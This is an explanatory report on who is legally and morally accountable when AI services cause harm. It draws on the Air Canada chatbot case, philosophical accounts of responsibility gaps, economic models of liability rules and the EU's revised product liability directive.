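# Who is accountable when an AI service causes harm, and what users expect to be told about it

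## What accountability means and who the parties are

When a chatbot or another AI service gives false advice, loses data or contributes to an injury, the loss may fall on the company that built the AI, the business that offered it, the person who used it or a bystander. Nobody can sue the software itself, so the law has to find a person or company behind it, and several companies are often involved. Lawyers and philosophers have argued over who should answer for the harm, and researchers have asked the public whom they blame.

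An early and fairly simple decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares after a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about them. According to its reply, a passenger who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to another page of the site that ruled out claims after the trip.

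Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38 (all sums in the case are in Canadian dollars), and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had given "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

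Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found the five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it had not taken reasonable care over the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. The airline's argument about the link failed because Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract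 terms for its flights, but never produced the relevant part. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

This is a weak precedent because Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee spoke for the airline, and Rivers decided the case on the documents without an oral hearing. Yet Jasper Wong, writing in the legal magazine *Counsel*, could find no other authority directly on a chatbot's negligent statements. The facts were also unusually easy because a screenshot preserved the false statement, only one company was in the dispute, and the loss was financial and fell on the person who had typed the question.

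### The parties

Air Canada was the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system to serve its own customers. Moffatt was both the user and the victim. A deployer usually relies on a developer, the company that builds the AI model, and may also rely on a separate provider, the company that offers an AI service to the public under its own name. The decision identifies neither, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

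The chain is shorter when a person uses ChatGPT directly. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an individual makes an agreement with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, although other terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI builds the model and offers the service, so it is both developer and provider, and there is no deployer. A business that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model is a deployer, and separate business terms apply. Even in direct use, another company may be involved, because OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* allow outside companies to run their own apps inside ChatGPT. The app maker might then have caused a bad booking or a lost file.

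| Role | Moffatt's flights | A person using ChatGPT at home | A customer using a shop's chatbot built on OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not identified | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Provider | Not identified | OpenAI | OpenAI, or a software firm that sells the finished chatbot |
| Deployer | Air Canada | None | The shop |
| User | Moffatt | The person typing | The customer |
| Third-party victim | None | Anyone else whom the use harms | Anyone else whom the use harms |

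A third-party victim has no contract with anybody in the chain and may not know that the AI service played a part. The estate of Suzanne Adams claims that she was such a victim. Her son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and in December 2025 the estate sued OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the complaint, the estate says she "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she could not see (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The suit was the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

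Statutes sometimes divide these roles differently. In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This covers much of what this report calls the developer. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A freelance translator who uses ChatGPT for a client is therefore a deployer, but someone who asks it about a rash at home is not.

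### Responsibility, accountability, liability and redress

People use these words loosely, which causes confusion. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame, regardless of what a court might do. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. Redress is what the injured person can obtain, such as money, a correction or an apology, and the process for obtaining it. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, warns that the meanings of responsibility, accountability and liability also differ across languages. French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of the English distinction between responsibility and accountability, which matters when comparing survey results across countries.

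Accountability is the hardest of them to pin down. The OECD describes it as an expectation that organisations will ensure their AI systems work properly and can show how they did so. Nobody in that description is in a position to punish a company that fails. A stricter definition comes from public administration. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The forum is whoever can demand an account: a court, a parliament, an auditor, even a journalist. The test has three parts:

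1. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it.
2. The forum can question the actor and discuss the answers.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars have disputed the last part, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thought that being held to account differs from volunteering information because a sanction is possible, even if no one imposes it. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanction" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still secure redress. He also did not count transparency as accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

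Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the same test to AI just as strictly: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He scorned the proposal that developers should release products freely and let dissatisfied customers discipline them, comparing it to a medieval king telling his barons to leave England if they thought he plundered too much. The comparison is a little unfair, since customers can leave a company more easily than barons could leave England. But a customer who switches chatbots after bad medical advice imposes only a small sanction and receives no explanation.

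*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, identifies much the same three phases. It also finds that the literature discusses "algorithmic actors", as well as individuals and organisations, as entities that might have to answer for harm. The law has not adopted this idea, and an AI system has no money to lose and no legal standing. Air Canada made an argument that came close to giving its chatbot that status, and it failed.

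Applying the test to Moffatt's dispute shows how much accountability and liability can differ. During the months of emails, Moffatt could ask questions and even got an admission, but could not impose any consequences. The tribunal could order the airline to pay, and did, but it never learned how the chatbot worked or why it had produced the false reply. The airline therefore became liable while giving hardly any account of itself. Conversely, a company may explain a failure fully to a regulator and owe the injured person nothing.

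### The legal concepts

Most claims for carelessness rest on negligence. According to Lawfare, a US legal publication, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In the Drexel News Blog's *Q+A*, law professor Anat Lior explains that strict liability can push companies to release only the safest versions of their systems, while negligence protects companies that acted prudently, which appeals to people worried about harming innovation.

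Strict liability for products usually requires a defect, meaning roughly that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It also requires a product, and software may not count as one. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Tom Whittaker, summarises a July 2026 legal statement on AI harms from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology. By his summary, the taskforce thinks purely software-based AI is unlikely to count as "goods" under the British statute of 1987, although a robot containing the same software would fall under it. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software.

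Causation normally requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result of that conduct. Where several parties each contributed to one harm and no contribution was enough on its own, an English court may accept that a party "materially contributed" to the damage. The court then apportions the fault, and so the cost, in percentages, and can assign a share to the victim. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the taskforce's statement, gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages.

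### Why AI makes them hard to apply

The first difficulty is that outputs vary. A developer cannot list in advance everything a chatbot will produce, and the same question may get a sound answer one day and a dangerous one the next. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a household robot. Its makers have tested it exhaustively and trained it to avoid people, yet it injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The makers might argue that no one could have foreseen this. The Commission responds that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism, and a machine moving around a home could obviously hurt a child. The makers can still argue that they took every reasonable precaution. If a court agrees, they have breached no duty and the family recovers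 nothing in negligence. Unpredictability may therefore matter less in deciding whether the harm was foreseeable than in deciding how much care was enough.

The second is the number of firms involved. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital that commissions a diagnostic system. One company supplies the underlying model, another prepares the data, a third adapts the model and a fourth writes the surrounding software. The hospital owes its patients a duty of care but had little control over the design. The data firm may have shaped the system considerably but has never dealt with a patient, so its duty is much less clear. General-purpose models add to the difficulty because a single model can be the foundation for a wide range of uses, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out. The taskforce thinks that the developer of such a model will in most circumstances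 escape liability for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, while the maker of a narrow application is more exposed. It also thinks that a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm from an AI "acting autonomously" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm. The two views are consistent, but under both, liability depends almost entirely on what a particular company should have expected, which the parties can dispute.

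The third is that the victim rarely sees how the system works. Proving why it produced a given output is likely to require expensive expert evidence, and the developer may resist disclosing technical details it considers trade secrets. Even the deployer may not know how the system works. Kun describes how the Houston school district used proprietary software to score its teachers, with jobs and pay at stake, although neither the teachers nor the district could get an explanation of the scores. The teachers won in court about a decade after the software's introduction. Moffatt avoided this problem because the wrong was visible in the words on the screen. Someone who alleges that months of conversation worsened an illness can't prove it just by pointing to the text.

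Opinions differ on how serious these difficulties are. The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system did (philosophers speak of a responsibility gap), though it adds that not every harm caused by humans leads to liability either. The taskforce, writing a year later, is confident that English courts can manage with the tools they have. It relies on legal principle and, so far, few judgments, and it concedes that opaque and highly autonomous systems are the difficult cases. Even if the taskforce is right about the law, an ordinary claimant may be unable to afford an expert.

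### Three separate questions

Much writing on the subject fails to distinguish who should pay for a harm, who does pay, and who people think pays. Deciding who should pay requires an argument about fairness, control and incentives. Who does pay is a matter of fact, and it depends only partly on legal rules. Contracts, insurance, settlements and the victim's persistence also affect it. Lior notes that most current AI injury disputes settle before a judge rules. Air Canada had offered Moffatt a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill. Accepting it and giving up would have left Moffatt with most of the loss, though the argument for making the airline pay would have been just as strong.

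People's beliefs about accountability can be wrong on both counts, but they still affect whether people complain, to whom, and how much they rely on the service. These beliefs are also hard to measure, because someone who answers "the developer" when a pollster asks who is responsible for an AI's mistake may mean that the developer deserves the blame, that it should pay, or that it is already required to pay.

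## Arguments over who should bear the loss

Philosophers usually ask whether it is fair to make a particular person answer for a harm, which depends on what that person knew and controlled. Economists ask how each party would behave if it had to pay for the harm. Both have to consider who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it, and who can spread the cost over enough people that it ruins nobody. With AI services these are often different parties, which explains much of the disagreement.

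### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. She started from the idea that people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault. She worried that computers make both conditions hard to establish, so that nobody takes responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she wrote with three co-authors, applied the barriers to machine learning and found that all four remained and that some had grown.

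The best-known problem is that of "many hands". When many people build a system, the person closest to a failure is often not the one who made the decisions behind it. Nissenbaum found this at four levels: no single person in a software company is responsible for every decision; separate teams write separate parts and borrow code from outsiders; the finished program depends on other programs; and all of them depend on hardware that may itself be at fault. Machine learning involves even more parties, as in the Law Commission's example of the hospital and its four suppliers. If a shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the shop can blame the model, and the developer can reply that the shop used it for something it wasn't designed to do.

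Nissenbaum's other barriers are excuses. Engineers can call an error a "bug" and treat bugs as a natural hazard of software. People can blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Companies can claim strong property rights over their software while disclaiming liability for what it does. Cooper and colleagues show how the first two work together in a hypothetical system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, the developers can say that the error falls within the 6% error rate they announced. If it performs worse than promised, they can call the shortfall a bug. Nobody answers to the patient in either case, even though people decided that 94% was good enough.

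The problem of many hands is mainly one of proof. Somebody may well have foreseen the harm and been able to prevent it, but the victim can't find out who. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that engineers can meet. Until they do, they favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that the "bad luck" does not stay with the victim. But when many people are involved, it is also hard to tell who is best placed. A legislature can get round this by naming one party in advance, though it will sometimes name the wrong one.

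### The responsibility gap

Better records would ease the problem of many hands, but they would not help with the problem Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where everyone knows who did what but it would still be unjust to blame anyone involved.

Matthias argues that a person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold has no fixed behaviour for instructions to describe. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will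 learn, so Matthias concludes that neither can justly be held responsible. He also thinks that society will not give up such machines.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the best possible average waiting time. But the lift learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer has to permit some errors while it learns. Matthias does not accept statistics as an answer, because knowing how 97% of lifts perform does not guarantee how this one will perform.

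This sets a very high standard for foresight. The lift's maker could not have known that this executive would wait on that day, but it could easily have foreseen that somebody would wait too long and programmed a maximum waiting time. The Law Commission's view that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable fits this case better than Matthias's demand for control over the specific act. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he calls this a different point. It is arguably central, since a company controls what it sells. A chatbot's developer usually trains the model before releasing it and can test it then, so it has more control than the lift's maker had, though not over every answer.

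Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them.

### Replies to the gap

AI Futures' online essay *AI and Moral Responsibility* responds with the history of lifts. Human operators were once answerable for lift accidents. When lifts no longer had operators, liability moved to the manufacturer for a faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance or the passenger for misuse, and nobody complained of a gap. Those lifts followed fixed instructions, so the comparison does not fully answer Matthias's argument. It does show that societies assign responsibility for machines partly by choice and can reassign it when the machines change.

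Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes much further and argues that AI produces too many responsible people. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who shrugged this off as bad luck would be callous. The parents can demand an explanation, and he owes them one. Kiener generalizes from this case that people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

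In AI cases, the condition applies to nearly everyone involved. Kiener imagines a self-driving car running software written by Carol, which speeds the car up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both Carol and Dan must answer for it. The testers, the interface designers and anyone else who contributed must answer for it too. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it.

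Kiener's account of what people owe each other after an accident is persuasive, but it is less useful to an injured person who needs compensation. The answer he requires can be as short as saying that one did one's best and failed. A person who took due care can still avoid both blame and any duty to pay. His account therefore explains why victims are owed an explanation, but leaves open who should compensate them, which liability law has to decide.

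A third reply is to accept the gap and partly welcome it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it, provided they accept that sometimes no one will be responsible. This argument might suit a choice between two patients who need the same bed, but it hardly applies to an airline's refund policy.

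### The moral crumple zone

When technology causes harm, blame often falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over the technology. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the person's expense.

Her main examples come from older kinds of automation. In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the plant running.

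The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was closer to today's AI. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Yet aviation research had long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching a machine for a long time.

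Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer before the public heard of the case. Elish was writing about public perceptions, which researchers have since tested on mock jurors, but courts may behave similarly. Botero Arcila writes in *AI Liability in Europe* (2023) that US scholars have found courts tend to hold the human supervisor of an automated system liable, rather than the company that designed or deployed it.

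Chatbot users can be put in a position like that of a safety driver in a self-driving car. A company may tell them to check every answer, even though they asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer. These users are poorly placed to bear the loss because they can't foresee which reply will be wrong, have only a late chance to prevent the harm, and have nobody to share the loss with. But a lawyer who files precedents invented by ChatGPT could have looked them up, so it is fair to blame the lawyer.

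### What each rule leads a provider to do

Economists mostly set blame aside and compare the behaviour that different rules produce. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users of an AI service suffers a $10,000 harm, so the expected harm is $10 per user. The provider can spend $5 per user on a precaution, such as further testing, that cuts the risk to 1 in 4,000 and the expected harm to $2.50. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $7.50 of expected harm per user for $5.

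Assume for now that every victim claims and receives full compensation. Assume also that a court finds the provider negligent if it skipped a precaution costing less than the harm it would have prevented. The provider then faces these costs per user:

| Rule | Cost of skipping the precaution | Cost of taking it | Cheaper choice | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $5 | Skip | $10 |
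| Negligence | $10 | $5 | Take | $2.50 |
| Strict liability | $10 | $7.50 | Take | $0 |

Without liability, the provider saves $5 by exposing its users to four times the risk. In a service with a million users, 1,000 people suffer the harm instead of 250. Both negligence and strict liability remove this incentive. The choice between them determines who bears the remaining $2.50, the cost of harm that happens even when the provider is careful.

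### Strict liability or negligence

The first argument for strict liability is that it makes the price of a service include the harm it causes. A provider that pays for all the harm must charge at least $7.50 per user to cover that harm and its precautions. Under negligence it needs to charge only $5, which leaves out $2.50 of harm. It can then profitably sell a service that is worth $6 to its users, even though the full cost is $7.50. Well-informed users would allow for the missing $2.50 themselves, but many users don't know about the risk, and bystanders have no say in the purchase.

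Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never think of. Under a negligence rule, a provider is liable only if it failed to do something a judge can identify, so it has little legal reason to do more than outsiders know to ask for. A strictly liable company gains from any precaution that saves more in damages than it costs, including research that only its own engineers understand. The victim also does not have to work out which of the many parties involved was careless, but may still have to prove a defect.

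By this argument, the loss should fall on the party that can foresee the harm, prevent it and absorb its cost. A large developer can often do all three, because it learns about types of harm from its own testing and from complaints, can change the model for every user at once, and can add the cost to its price. It is much less able to foresee what a particular deployer will do with the model. A small company that sells a chatbot built on somebody else's model may be unable to prevent the error or stay in business after a claim.

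Supporters of negligence can point out that their rule produces the same precaution in the example while leaving the provider liable for less. A company that took proper care owes nothing, which answers Matthias's objection to punishing people for what they could not control. People who know they may bear some of the loss also have a reason to be careful themselves. Full compensation weakens that reason unless the court reduces the award for a careless victim.

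The better argument for negligence is that the provider does not collect all the benefits of its service. A free chatbot may help someone who could never afford a lawyer recover a deposit from a landlord, and the provider earns little or nothing from this. If it has to pay for all the harm its advice causes while collecting only a fraction of the benefit, it may withdraw a service that does more good than harm. This argument is weaker for a paid product whose price already reflects much of its value.

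A court needs more information to apply a negligence rule, however. In the example, the judge has to know that the precaution existed, what it cost and how much it reduced the risk, and the company holds most of that information. If the judge sets the standard too low, a provider can meet it cheaply and leave its users to bear the rest of the harm.

### Leaving the loss with users or deployers

The opposing view is that users should bear the loss, because a developer cannot see how people use its answers. A hospital knows whether a chatbot is scheduling appointments or advising on doses, and a lawyer knows which citation will go before a judge. If these users can easily check the answers, it may be wasteful to make the developer pay for errors they could have caught, and they will check more carefully if they bear the loss.

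De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, turned this into a mathematical model. An expert such as a doctor (the "operator") chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth *V* to the expert, but with probability *q* it goes wrong, causing a client harm *H* and the expert a reputational loss *d*. The expert can first buy a recommendation from an AI. Some recommendations are hallucinations, which rest on false information and are no better than a coin toss. Checking costs the expert *k* and exposes a hallucination with probability *m*.

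If the expert operating the AI is liable, they weigh the whole harm and make the right decisions about when to check the AI's advice and when to take the risk. Developer liability distorts both decisions, because an expert who follows the advice can shift the liability to the developer. With the values De Chiara and colleagues use as an illustration (*V* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *d* = 4, *k* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.8), their formulas imply that a liable expert ignores an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time, checks its favourable recommendations if it is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and trusts a more accurate AI without checking. An expert who can shift the liability follows every favourable recommendation without checking, however inaccurate the AI is.

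The absence of liability can also lead experts to use AI too little. An expert with a reputation to lose may realise that, without liability, they would never check the AI's output. If the AI is not very accurate, they may then refuse to use it at all, even where using it with checks would be worthwhile.

So far the model favours operator liability, but the developer also chooses how much to spend on accuracy. The buyer cannot see this spending, so the developer cannot charge for it directly. If only the operator is liable, the developer spends nothing and accuracy stays at the level existing technology provides. If the developer is liable, greater accuracy reduces the damages it expects to pay. Each unit of accuracy saves it *qH*/2 when nobody checks, and (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 when the expert does. With the values above, the expert's checks reduce this saving from 3 to 0.6, so the developer may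 spend less on accuracy.

Operator liability works better than developer liability only where it leads experts to make worthwhile checks, and only while the technology is moderately accurate. In the model's illustration, developer liability becomes better once the technology is right about 83% of the time before any further investment. Splitting the loss weakens both the expert's incentive to check and the developer's incentive to improve the AI. Experts could instead escape liability by proving that they checked, but some would then waste time on checks that only protect themselves. With no liability, experts have only their reputations to worry about and developers have no reason to improve the AI, which produces the worst of both results in the model.

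The model assumes one developer and one expert who correctly judges how accurate the AI is likely to be. A worried parent asking a chatbot about a fever probably can't make that judgment. De Chiara and colleagues note that a user who suffers the whole harm already has the incentives of a liable operator, without any legal rule. This is the best economic argument for leaving a loss with the user, but it applies only when the user can judge and check the answer, and leaving the loss there gives the developer no incentive to invest in accuracy. If buyers could observe accuracy, they would pay more for better systems, and operator liability would then lead developers to invest the right amount too. Leaving losses with users and deployers is therefore easier to defend where they have reliable information about how often a service goes wrong.

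A further difficulty is that the right person to check an answer may be unable to pay for the harm, as when a freelance adviser's client loses a house. In an earlier model, which De Chiara and colleagues discuss, the economists Hay and Spier suggest making the manufacturer cover whatever the user cannot pay. A third-party victim who took no part in the conversation also cannot be expected to guard against the harm.

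### Spreading the cost

The insurance argument for making the provider pay is that a $10,000 loss can ruin a household, while adding $2.50 to the price of the service to cover such losses would ruin nobody. If the provider in the example takes its precaution and has a million users in a year, it can expect 250 harms costing $2.5 million in total. If the harms are independent of each other, the number will fall between about 219 and 281 in 19 years out of 20. The provider or its insurer can plan for that, and each user in effect buys a small insurance policy with the service.

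Matthias also mentions in passing that societies already use taxation and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. On this view, even where there is a responsibility gap, a public fund could compensate victims without deciding whom to blame.

But AI harms may not be independent. A faulty update to a popular model can mislead many people on the same day. If it injured 1 user in 100, the same provider would face 10,000 claims worth $100 million, a loss that the average of ordinary years would not predict. Insurers manage risks best when only a few of their customers have large losses in the same year.

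The party best able to spread a cost is not necessarily the one that should control the risk. Users could buy their own insurance, as travellers do, but then the provider would save nothing by being careful unless the insurers could recover their payouts from it. A provider's own liability insurance has a similar weakness if a reckless company pays the same premium as a safe one. If the ability to spread costs were the only test, the richest company would also have to pay for everything, including harms it could neither foresee nor prevent.

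### When few victims claim

The figures above hold only if victims claim. If only one in five does, and all of those claims succeed, skipping the precaution under strict liability now costs the provider $2 per user in damages. Taking it costs $5.50, which is $5 for the precaution and $0.50 in damages. Under negligence, skipping it costs $2 and taking it costs $5. The precaution is worth as much to society as before, but under both rules the provider does better by skipping it.

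In this example, negligence deters the provider only if more than half of victims claim, and strict liability only if more than two-thirds do. Strict liability needs the higher share because even a careful provider has to pay some damages. Negligence isn't necessarily the better deterrent in practice, since it is harder to prove and more claims would probably fail. The threat of losing customers might also push the provider to take the precaution, but under strict liability the threatened loss would have to exceed $3.50 per user.

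A court could restore the incentive by multiplying each award by five, but claimants would receive $50,000 each for a $10,000 harm, and the other four-fifths of victims would still receive nothing. If more victims claimed, more would be compensated. Some don't claim because they never learn that an AI service contributed to their loss, or because they don't know whom to ask. Elish adds that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights, so a moral crumple zone can protect a company even where the law would not.

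The provider has little financial reason to correct such beliefs. While one victim in five claims, a strictly liable provider that skips the precaution pays $2 per user. If it told every victim how to claim and they all did, its cheapest option would be to take the precaution and pay $7.50 per user.

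## What the law on the books says

Some victims never claim compensation because they cannot prove what went wrong or do not know which company to claim it from. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) is meant to help with both problems. It replaces a 1985 directive designed for physical goods, and EU member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The United States has no equivalent, so an injured American relies mainly on state negligence and product liability law, which a few recent statutes have adjusted for AI.

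### What the EU directive covers

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. This includes a free chatbot if a company supplies it in the course of business, but not open-source software that people develop and share outside any commercial activity.

It is less clear whether the directive covers the text a chatbot produces. Its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021, under the old law, that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. A chatbot's developer could argue the same about a false answer. The claimant could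 reply that a newspaper only prints what somebody wrote, while a chatbot's answer comes from running the software, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Until courts decide, victims will probably do better to base their claim on a flaw in the chatbot's design, such as a missing safeguard, than on a single false sentence.

The victim can sue the manufacturer, which includes the software's developer and any company that puts its own name on the product. A shop that offers a chatbot under its own brand may be liable as a manufacturer, and the underlying model's developer may be liable for a defective component. The victim can claim the whole loss from either company and leave them to settle their shares. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If the victim can't find a responsible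 company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. These rules ease the problem of many hands because the victim does not have to work out who was careless.

Liability is strict, but the victim still has to show a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is safety, a chatbot is not defective merely for being unhelpful or often wrong. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some kinds of misuse, and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that follows. Matthias concluded the opposite about learning machines.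 A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling users to check every answer would not be a complete defence.

### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For someone who blames an illness on months of conversation, that would usually be hopeless without the developer's records. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has presented a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The company may have to compile material that does not yet exist as a document, and the court can require it in a form a non-specialist can understand. Judges must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, calls the disclosure rule a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered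 little disclosure.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

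The most important presumption for AI applies when a claimant has seen the company's evidence but still faces "excessive difficulties" because the case is technically complex. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how the AI works to use the rule. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption easier to obtain, although the directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own.

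A company can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence does little for makers of online services, because it is unavailable when the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control. A company can also argue that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what its own engineers knew. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this "development risk" defence, as Finland will, but any new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products and justified by the public interest. Germany keeps the defence, with its existing exception for genetic engineering.

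A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. A company cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability to the victim under the directive. The victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but must normally sue within ten years of the product's release. *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post for small businesses, explains that small claims also become easier because victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026).

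### Three losses under the directive

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised psychological injury | Yes | Showing that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness |
| Destroyed personal files | Yes, if the owner did not use them for work | Putting a price on files of mainly sentimental value |
| A tax penalty after wrong advice | No | Finding another legal basis for the claim |

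Suppose a user develops serious depression after months of conversation with a chatbot. The directive treats psychological damage as personal injury only if doctors recognise and certify it, and if it affects the person's general health and could require treatment. The user could claim the cost of therapy and lost income, and compensation for suffering where national law allows it. But a diagnosis does not establish what caused the illness, so the claim would depend heavily on disclosure and the presumptions.

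In the second case, an AI system deletes ten years of family photographs while tidying a laptop. The owner can claim the cost of recovering them. If a free backup exists, there is no material loss to compensate. If the photographs cannot be recovered, any payment for their sentimental value depends on national law. The directive excludes data that the owner used for work, even partly. A freelancer who also used the photographs in a client's brochure could not claim for them, but could claim for a damaged laptop used both at home and at work.

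The directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury, damaged property or destroyed data. If a chatbot wrongly tells a taxpayer that some income is exempt and the tax office imposes a €2,000 penalty, the taxpayer cannot recover the penalty under the directive. Moffatt's overpaid air fare would not be covered either. The taxpayer can still sue for breach of contract or under national rules on fault, but the directive's presumptions and its ban on contractual exclusions would not apply.

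### The withdrawn directive and the late countries

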